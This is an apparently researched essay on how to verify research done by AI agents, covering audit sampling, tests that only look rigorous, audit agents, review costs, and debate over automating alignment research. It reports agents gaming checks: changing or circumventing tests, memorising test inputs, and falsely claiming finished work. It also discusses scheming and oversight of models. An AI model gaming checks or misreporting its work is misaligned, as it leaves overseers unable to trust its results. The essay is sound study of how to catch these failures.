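Sampling also fails when the agent can predict what the checker will examine, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. If developers train agents on whether their reports pass an audit, and auditors always check the abstract and the first table, the training could reward care only in those places.

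The checker should therefore wait until the agent has submitted the report, code and data, record the hashes of all the files, and only then draw the sample. An agent can predict that its headline claims will be checked, but this matters less because the checker examines all of them. For the other claims, a random number generator is better than choosing by hand, since an agent could learn which claims a person tends to pick.

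If an agent can keep resubmitting a flawed report, the report may eventually pass even when the agent can't predict which results will be checked. A large report with a 5% error rate has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 checks. If the agent submits it 20 times without correcting it, and each attempt gets a fresh sample, the chance that it passes at least once is about 63%. The laboratory should log failed audits and require the agent to explain and correct the cause before it tries again.

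### AI checks on every paper, human checks on a sample

*The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research, checked papers by human economists. Refine drew 100 at random from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a human reviewer looked for serious errors. One in ten papers had at least one grave error. If the reviewers judged every paper correctly, the 95% confidence interval for this share is about 5% to 18%.

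The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the reviewers. The APE project's figure of 842 faulty papers has no sampling error, because the AI verifier checked all 1,000 papers in the set, but the verifier could have raised false alarms or missed errors. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because the projects used different procedures.

A human sample could correct the AI verifier's count without repeating all its work. Suppose experts read 60 of the 842 papers with reported severe errors and confirm a severe error in 48, or 80%. They also read 60 of the other 158 papers and find a severe error in 6, or 10%. The estimate for the whole set is then

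(0.80 × 842 + 0.10 × 158) / 1,000 ≈ 69%

The experts would have read 120 papers instead of 1,000. They need to read some flagged and some unflagged papers, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal the verifier's false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

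## When do logs, tests and replications only look rigorous?

Suppose the deception report ends with a list of safeguards. The agent kept a full log, its unit tests pass and run every line of the scoring code, a second agent reproduced the 12%, an AI reviewer approved the report, and the reproducibility checklist is complete. All of this could be true even though the parser counts 100 unreadable verdicts as honest. The agent may have copied the expected values in its tests from the parser's output, the second agent may have used the same parser, and the reviewer may approve every report.

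Verification theater means checks that look rigorous but would pass whether or not the result is right. The name adapts "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. The security expert Bruce Schneier coined that term in the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, according to *Security Theater*, a page on the history of the phrase. *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the example of office buildings that check visitors' photo ID. A visitor who means harm can usually show a genuine card, so the guard lets in dangerous and harmless people alike.

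*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how auditing spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Power argues that people demanded more from audits than audits could deliver, and that organizations formalized their work to make it auditable. Even when nobody intends to deceive, an auditor can then end up confirming that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths without learning whether the reviews prevent any.

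The book supports the claim that audits can drift in this way better than the claim that they usually do. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists criticisms of the book, including its focus on the UK and a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because they show the effect.

### What a pass is worth

A useful question about any check is whether it would have come out differently if the result had been wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 results are wrong. The value of a pass depends on how many right and wrong results pass:

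share wrong after a pass = wrong results that pass / all results that pass

| Check | Right results that pass | Wrong results that pass | Share wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30% |
| Misses 90% of wrong results | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 27/97 = 28% |
| Misses 20% of wrong results | 70 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 6/76 = 8% |
| Rejects half of all results at random | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 30% |

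The second check finds three errors, but a reader learns almost nothing from a pass. The last check looks strict because it fails half of what it checks, yet it is as uninformative as approving everything, so a high failure rate doesn't prove rigor.

Each additional weak check helps only a little. If five checks each miss 90% of wrong results, and their misses are unrelated, about 59% of wrong results will still pass all five. A single check that misses 20% does much better.

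A check that detects one kind of error can also be useless for detecting another. For example, a matching hash can show that a data file hasn't changed, but it only looks rigorous when the report cites it as evidence that the labels are right.

Six forms of empty check seem especially likely in agent-run work:

| Form | Why it would pass a wrong result | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| A log nobody reads | The evidence of a fault is there, but no person or program looks for it | Nobody can name a decision that the log changed |
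| Tests written from the code's own output | The expected value is whatever the code returned | The tests give no derivation of the expected values |
| High coverage without meaningful assertions | The tests run the code but hardly check the answer | Deliberately breaking the code makes no test fail |
| A replication that copies the original code | Both versions contain the same mistake | The two programs share files, odd names or unexplained constants |
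| An AI reviewer that always approves | Approval doesn't depend on the report | It also approves a report with an obvious planted error |
| A checklist filled in by the agent being checked | The agent's "yes" is another unverified claim | The answers don't point to any file |

### Tests that expect the wrong answer

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had five language models write 233,300 short Python programs, half from deliberately vague or defective instructions, and found 73,785 faulty programs by comparing them with reference solutions. They then removed the easier faults and kept the hardest remaining one for each task and model, which left 6,066.

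A language model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. The researchers repeatedly drew small sets of these tests with the same coverage as the full collection. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, or the share of decisions in the code for which they run both outcomes. The researchers also drew sets using mutation testing, which scores tests by how many deliberate changes to the code they detect.

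The selected tests triggered 32–39% of the faults, meaning that the faulty program gave a different output from the reference solution. But they detected only 1–2%, because their assertions, the lines that specify the right answer, mostly passed even when the output was wrong. In the deception experiment, the equivalent would be a test that expects the faulty parser's 0.20 for the five-verdict list. Such a test makes the bug harder to fix, because it fails once the parser is corrected.

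Hiding the code helps somewhat. When the model saw only the task description and an input that triggered the fault, average detection rose from about 2% to 8% for tests chosen by mutation testing, with a best case of 29%. Detection did not change for tests chosen by coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only the assertions changed, not the inputs. That explanation is puzzling, because detection depends on the assertions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

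The 1–2% figure applies only to difficult faults, and most of the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger agent would probably write better assertions, but the tests ran faulty code far more often than they detected the fault, so coverage is a poor measure of a test suite.

Some agent-written tests barely check anything. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how six models worked on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but it can't make a test fail. Someone who judges verification by the number of test files will therefore overestimate how much the agent checked.

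The number of test files an agent writes is also a poor guide to whether its work is correct. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Other differences between the models could explain this gap, so the researchers also changed the instructions given to four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The models started or stopped writing them as requested on 37–93% of problems, but the number solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. Agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result applies only to the extra tests they wrote.

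A good test can lose its value when the agent works toward passing it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites two benchmarks that show this. In SpecBench, leading coding agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones that combined several features. The faults ranged from incomplete features to programs that had memorized the test inputs. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Agents frequently changed or circumvented these tests.

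### Copied replications and automatic approval

A checker can test whether a second agent's replication is separate by changing a copy of the original code. For example, the checker could alter the first agent's scoring script to return 20% instead of 12%, put it wherever the second agent could have found the original, and repeat the replication. If the second agent's result also moves to about 20%, that agent is relying on the original code, because the result of a separate reimplementation should not change.

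Systems that run experiments in a loop can also seem to check themselves. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that choose and run their next experiments without a person. In seven, the loop was a mechanical re-run, and in an eighth, the developers claimed validation without an external check. The ninth was the only one with external validation inside the loop, and it predates language model agents. These classifications are fairly uncertain because the survey's two coders often disagreed about how autonomous a system was.

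An AI reviewer's approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether it is lenient, because a reviewer that approves 95% of reports may have seen mostly good ones. Ding and colleagues write that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Current models are much better, but they still differ widely. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, the best reviewer missed 29 of 100 planted errors and the worst missed 70. If 30% of reports were wrong, and the two reviewers approved wrong reports at those rates and approved every correct one, 11% of the best reviewer's approvals and 23% of the worst one's would be mistaken.

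The checker can submit reports in pairs to test whether a reviewer approves them automatically. For example, both reports say that deception fell to 12%, but the label file gives 12% for one and 25% for the other. A reviewer that approves both has not compared the number with the file, even if it writes that it did.

Checklists are the easiest check to fake unintentionally. An agent that has overlooked the 40 leaked test items will sincerely answer "yes" to "Are the training and test data separate?" Ding and colleagues propose a checklist in which each entry states the failure it addresses and the minimum acceptable evidence. To show that the data are separate, the agent would have to supply the output of a search for overlap, and a program can repeat that search.

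It is much less clear whether checklists make papers more accurate. The survey found that research systems release code far more often than seeds or traces, which suggests that researchers could easily tick a "code available" box without making their result checkable. But the survey did not compare papers written with and without a checklist. A convincing study would make that comparison and count errors in the papers, because counting completed boxes would only measure compliance.

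### Planting errors to measure a check

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a check belongs in the second or third row of the table of pass rates. The most direct way to find out is to plant errors, as Litvak did:

1. Make copies of finished work and plant one known error in each. Keep some copies unchanged.
2. Confirm that each error really changes the result or makes a claim false.
3. Mix the copies with ordinary work, so that the checker does not know which ones are tests.
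4. Count the share of errors caught and the share of unchanged copies that the checker wrongly flags.
5. Repeat when the model, the prompt or the software that runs the check changes.

The list of planted errors should be kept away from the agents, and the copies should never return to the real project.

Suppose a laboratory plants 50 errors in the deception project and adds 50 unchanged copies. The check catches 40 of the errors and flags 5 of the unchanged copies. If 30% of ordinary results are wrong, about 6 wrong results and 63 right ones would pass out of every 100 checked, so 6/69, or 9%, of the passes would be mistaken. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught is 66% to 90%, which corresponds to between 5% and 14% of passes being mistaken.

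Sion and April used planted faults to compare an agent's own tests with those of a separate verifier. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. The verifier was the same model in a fresh session. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults, and repeated the whole process five times.

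The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier's tests caught eleven faults more often, the agent's caught one more often, and both caught the other 34 equally often. The two sets of tests did equally well on the loans service. A typical fault tied the key that prevents a duplicate payment to a login session instead of to the user. The agent had programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it.

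GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught no more than the agent's own tests did. The comparison involved only one pair of models, so the result may reflect how good GPT-5.5 is at this task rather than the value of using a different model.

The verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of the agent's 15 finished programs, even though all 15 were correct. The main cause was the researchers' own software, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed and recorded them as failures. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. In one run, the agent correctly explained the problem in its reply, but the researchers discovered it only after all the runs had finished.

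Even with the software corrected, the verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 programs, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a program, and a suite of 100 tests with that error rate has about an even chance of containing at least one. A laboratory that measured only the 95.4% would have missed this problem. People who see constant false alarms also tend to start ignoring them.

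The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to catch than real ones. Someone has to think of each error before planting it, and the errors that cause the most trouble are often those nobody thought of. Sion and April could not test this because their agent produced no faulty programs of its own. But in another study, a subset of tests, chosen because it caught as many artificial faults as the full collection, triggered only 32% of the difficult faults that language models had made. Hamidi and colleagues, who ran that study, conclude that language models make different mistakes from those that standard fault injection imitates.

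If a check catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the share of passed results that are wrong can be 20% rather than 8%, so it seems sensible to treat the catch rate measured on planted errors as optimistic. Reusing real errors from earlier projects would make the test more realistic. Reporting the catch rate separately for each type of error would also help, because the average can look respectable even if the check catches every changed number but no omitted runs.

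### When a weak check is better than none

There is a reasonable case for imperfect checks, partly because many faults are simple. Hamidi and colleagues set aside 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty programs in their study (59%) as too easy, meaning that at least a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault. If the tests were independent, ten random ones would trigger such a fault at least 94% of the time. This support is somewhat weaker than it sounds because a test can trigger a fault without detecting it, but no clever assertion is needed when a program crashes or returns an empty file.

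Checks also leave evidence that people can use later, for example to settle a dispute, even if nobody reads the logs at first. Sion and April had kept every test, so they could correct their software and rescore the whole study without querying a model again.

Finally, checks may deter carelessness. A researcher who has to publish the log of runs has a reason to look at it first. This argument applies better to people than to agents, which have no reputation to protect. If developers reward agents for passing a check, the agents may become more careful or may only get better at passing it.

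Reassurance can be useful when people overestimate a risk. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that puts electronic tags on newborns to prevent abduction. The risk in the United States was about 1 in 375,000, so the tags mainly calm parents, and Schneier considers this worthwhile because it brings their fear closer to the real risk. The same reasoning would justify a reassuring check in research only if readers trusted agents' results less than they should. When 30% of results are wrong and a check barely changes that, reassurance makes readers' confidence less accurate.

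The harm comes from what people stop doing. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of wrong results, and that the human and automatic checks miss unrelated errors. Out of 100 results, 30 of them wrong, this many errors would remain:

| Automatic check | Errors left if people review as carefully as before | Errors left if people stop reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 30 |
| Misses 90% of wrong results | 5.4 | 27 |
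| Misses 20% of wrong results | 1.2 | 6 |

Adding the weak check to human review helps a little, but replacing human review with it raises the number of errors that get through from 6 to 27. If a passing result makes reviewers slightly less attentive, so that they catch less than about 78% of the remaining errors instead of 80%, more errors get through than with human review alone. The stronger check could replace human review without letting more errors through, but only if its 20% miss rate also holds for real errors.

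## How much human checking do these practices remove?

A strong automatic check can take over part of a human reviewer's work, but there seem to be no published measurements of how many hours these practices would save together. The available studies suggest that software can do much of the work of confirming that an experiment ran as described, but it seems to save reviewers much less time on deciding what the result means.

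### Four parts of a review

The verification burden is the time and skill a person needs before they can responsibly rely on a result. Suppose a full review of the deception experiment takes five hours, divided as follows (the hours are invented):

| Part | Hours | What the reviewer does | What reduces the work | What adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the study | 1 | Learns how the training worked and what counts as deceptive | Claim table; an agent that answers questions about the records | Long reports and extra files |
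| Checking execution | 2 | Confirms that the run took place and that code and data match the report | Run records, unit tests, data validation, automatic re-runs | Setting up tests; repairing re-runs that crash |
| Following up alarms | 0.5 | Finds out whether a failed test or a mismatch is a real error | Lineage graph that shows where a number came from | Every new check that can raise a false alarm |
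| Judging the result | 1.5 | Decides whether 12% means more honesty, and whether it matters | Sanity-check baselines; replication on new data | Control results and disagreements to interpret |

Suppose the practices halve the time needed to understand the study, to 30 minutes, and cut the time for checking execution, previously the largest part of the review, to 15 minutes. Suppose they also double the time spent on alarms to an hour, while judging the result still takes an hour and a half. The review then takes 3.25 hours, only about a third less than before. Audit sampling instead reduces the number of claims a person reviews, but not the time spent on each.

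### What it costs to re-run a study by hand

The best labor figures are for checking execution, because some journals pay people to do it. The American Journal of Political Science has the Odum Institute, a social science center at the University of North Carolina, re-run authors' analyses before publication. Most papers fail the first round, according to the journal editor's blog (AJPS 2019), even though the institute only re-runs the analyses.

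According to Inside Higher Ed, the work takes an average of eight person-hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release. *Political Science*, a page from the reproducible computing project Whole Tale, gives a figure of roughly six hours as of 2019 and reports that only 10% of submissions pass without revision. The errors are generally minor, such as missing documentation or a table that doesn't reproduce exactly. The process adds a median of 53 days to publication, but authors spend much of that time revising their files.

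An agent could probably do most of this. The reviewer agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* needed 20 to 73 minutes per study, though each study came with a script that regenerated its numbers. For studies like those in the journal, automatic re-runs could therefore save up to six or eight hours per study, minus the time people spend on re-runs that fail.

Leaving everything to the agent may reduce accuracy. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a large 2025 exercise that compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams, in which the AI-led teams did worse. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

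### Finding errors with an audit agent

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how records help a reviewer. It describes a system that does research in rounds, with a scientist able to choose the hypothesis for each one. After every step, the system saves the agents' conversations, the results, the running report and the current code. A separate audit agent can search these records and answer questions about them, but in the tests it could not change them.

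In an automatic test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the work look better, inflating numbers, deleting caveats and describing validation that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

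The auditor reached an F1 of 0.965 with the records, about the score it would get by missing one error and raising one false alarm in every 50 claims. Its F1 fell to 0.268 when it had only the report, well below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every claim.

The auditor did less well on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, and the gap was wider with smaller auditing models. Some of the missed errors show why:

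- An altered claim about Kosmos's data raised the coverage in one wavelength band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary merely pointed to another file with the true figure.
- The coding agent had warned that it used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion of this warning. The evidence was still in the records but scattered across separate experiments.

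A complete record can therefore still be hard to audit if it is badly organized. The comparison favors DiscoveryAgent somewhat, since its developers ran the test and had designed its records for this purpose. The planted errors also differed between systems, but DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

In this test, an altered claim always contradicted the records. The faulty parser in the deception experiment created no such contradiction, because 12% appears in both the logs and the report. An auditor would have to read the code and recognize the mistake, and the F1 of 0.965 doesn't measure how often it would.

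Queen and colleagues also tested people. Eight participants received the same paper with 36 planted errors, none of them obvious, and had one hour to find as many as they could. Half of them also had the research records and an audit agent:

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
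| Findings that match a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the claim that the audit agent helped people find 14 times as many errors depends on a single success in the group without it. A second success there would have halved the ratio. That group also had only the paper and code and was not allowed to use any AI, so the study can't separate the value of DiscoveryAgent's records from the value of having an AI tool.

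The study also did not measure time saved, since every participant had one hour. Even with the audit agent, participants each found only about 10% of the planted errors, so an hour was far from enough for a thorough review. They also reported 19 findings that matched no planted error. Some may be real errors and others false alarms, so someone would have to check them all. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

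Real projects gave more encouraging examples. In a protein project, an audit agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data, and in which round. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state and repeated only the rounds after it. In a genetics project, an audit found that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which makes no biological sense. The code ran correctly, and it took knowledge of biology to see why the round's conclusion was unreliable.

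### Good execution and a weak conclusion

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows how much can be left to judge after an experiment has run properly. The Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting differences between the data a model receives in use and the data it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to graphics processors. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

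The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents executed the work well. They debugged their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Helper agents did invent or misrepresent results five times, but the lead agent caught the problem each time.

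The reviewers objected to the choice of data and to the reasoning. In the project on changing data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Re-running the code would confirm every number but leave this gap in the argument. In the project on personas, the reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it tested.

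The papers were also hard to understand. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of them, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The AI reviewers that had spotted many of the same weaknesses listed the serious ones among many minor concerns, and mostly recommended a "weak reject" for work the experts considered a clear rejection. A person reading these AI reviews would still have to work out which objections mattered.

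*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports in its summary that grading took the experts days and that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The team wanted to explain why the agents failed, while a reader only needs to decide whether to trust the result, so the hundred hours aren't a fair estimate of how long a review takes. But even the grading took a long time compared with the six to eight hours it takes to re-run a political science paper.

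This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the study. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, but newer models may do better.

### One hundred studies and an automatic screen

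If people can't review every study in full, they can use automatic checks to decide which ones to review. Suppose agents produce 100 studies, of which 20 are wrong. An automatic screen flags 80% of the wrong studies and 25% of the sound ones. People spend five hours on each flagged study, find every error in it, and accept the unflagged studies without review.

The screen flags 16 wrong studies and 20 sound ones, so people review 36 studies in 180 hours instead of 100 studies in 500 hours, and four wrong studies get through. If they reviewed 36 studies at random, they would find only about seven of the wrong ones and miss 13, so the screen is useful even though more than half its flags are false alarms.

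These rates are invented but close to the 78% and 30% that Luo and colleagues measured for a judge with logs and code. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Studies reviewed | Hours | Wrong studies that pass | Share of accepted-unread studies that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 180 | 4 | 6% |
| Only 5 studies are wrong | 28 | 139 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 studies are wrong | 52.5 | 263 | 10 | 21% |
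| The screen flags 5% of sound studies | 20 | 100 | 4 | 5% |
| The screen flags 60% of sound studies | 64 | 320 | 4 | 11% |
| The screen catches 95% of wrong studies | 39 | 195 | 1 | 2% |
| The screen catches 40% of wrong studies | 28 | 140 | 12 | 17% |

The last row takes fewer human hours than the original example because the screen misses more errors. A report that gives the hours a screen saves should therefore also give the number of wrong studies that pass. In the original example, the laboratory saves 320 hours and accepts four wrong studies, which is 80 hours saved per wrong study. That may be a good trade when choosing which ideas to explore next, but it would be a bad one if a single wrong study could lead someone to release a dangerous model.

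On a small project, setting up the screen can take more time than it saves. Suppose the screen takes 100 hours to build and test, plus half an hour per study to prepare the records. The total for 100 studies rises from 180 to 330 hours, still less than the 500 needed to review them all in full. For 20 studies, the total is 146 hours, compared with 100 for full review. The screen saves 5 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 2.7 hours per study, so it recovers the 100 hours of set-up after about 37 studies.

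Good records can also make alarms quicker to check. If the lineage graph lets a reviewer dismiss each of the 20 false alarms in one hour instead of five, the 180 hours fall to 100. That saves as much time as cutting the false-alarm rate from 25% to 5%, and it may be easier.

The assumption that people recognize every error is too generous. If a full review catches only 80% of the wrong studies it covers, reviewing every study would miss four wrong ones, and reviewing only the flagged studies would miss about seven. People can also judge quality very differently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments in which two committees assessed the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

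### When agents produce more work

A screen can reduce the review hours per study while the total hours rise. If agents produce 300 studies instead of 100, the original screen leaves 108 for people to review. Reviewing them takes 540 hours, compared with 500 hours for reviewing all of the first 100, and 12 wrong studies still pass.

Something similar has happened in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

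| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Automated review didn't reduce the total amount of human reviewing. If these shares and the growth in volume cover the same periods, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89), and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

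It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the share accepted, which could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also covers only one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI. And reversing a change to a program is usually easier than withdrawing a research finding that others have built on.

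### Errors that more hours would not find

In the model with 100 studies, people could find the four missed errors by reviewing everything. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI safety research will contain errors that neither people nor agents recognize, however long they look.

The paper considers a plan in which agents do much of the safety research on their successors. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so its argument is about honest mistakes.

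Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because they can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the powerful model. These judgments are hard to supervise, and if developers train agents on people's flawed judgments, the agents will learn to repeat the mistakes.

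Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose five studies each find no deception in a new model, and each has a 10% chance of missing deception when it is present. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But if all five use the same judge, and there is a 5% chance that this judge can't recognize the model's kind of deception, that chance is at least 5%. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

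Human research also has these problems, but the paper gives five reasons to expect errors in agents' research to be harder to find. One is that training rewards work that reviewers approve of. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and a set of reports contains ten of each. The reviewer catches ten of the 20 errors, or 50%. If training removes the kinds of error that the reviewer caught, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. At the same rates, the reviewer would catch an average of 1.8 of those ten, or 18%. The reports would have half as many errors, but the reviewer would be much less likely to notice each remaining one.

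The other four reasons are:

- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is for.
- Agents that share weights and training data make more similar mistakes than human researchers do.
- Agents can produce so much evidence that people overlook the connections between studies.
- Future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

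Other sciences often correct such errors over time. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

The argument is plausible, but direct evidence is hard to get because any documented error has already been detected. The paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but people found those errors. The reasoning about training and correlated evidence supports the argument better, though nobody yet knows how large either effect will be.

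### The case for empirical feedback

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He wrote in 2025, before that paper appeared, that "we have a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, though he also listed many ways it could fail.

Carlsmith distinguishes between empirical and conceptual alignment research. He thinks empirical research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating because experiments give them feedback. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to develop better oversight methods, which would then help people supervise conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on how training generalizes, how to detect scheming, and how AI can help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone.

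Carlsmith also points out that a reviewer can evaluate the process behind research as well as the result. People do this with colleagues when they have good reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, but better tools for understanding models could provide some of it. Many other industries will also need to evaluate AI work they can't easily check, so he expects a lot of work on the problem. He cautions that mistakes may do less harm in those industries, and that solutions might come too late for alignment research.

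Both sides therefore see better oversight as necessary, and they differ mainly on how much of the difficult judgment can wait until oversight improves. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, even tasks that look purely technical contain many small judgments, such as which behaviors to test for and how to read a model's response. If those judgments are systematically wrong, the experiments meant to improve oversight could be misleading. The paper also argues that existing methods of dividing a hard task into easier ones are unlikely to handle correlated evidence.

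Carlsmith's approach seems strongest where researchers can create a problem with a known answer. They could train some models to deceive in particular ways, leave others unchanged, and measure how often a new oversight method tells them apart. This would provide feedback without releasing a dangerous model, but it would not show how well the method works on forms of deception nobody thought to create, or on models much more capable than those tested.

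For the deception experiment, new test items and fresh training runs can determine whether the method lowers the measured rate of deception in a small model, but not whether a much more capable model trained the same way would be safe to release. Automatic checks could reduce the human work needed to answer the first question to an hour or two, but there is no comparable estimate for the second.
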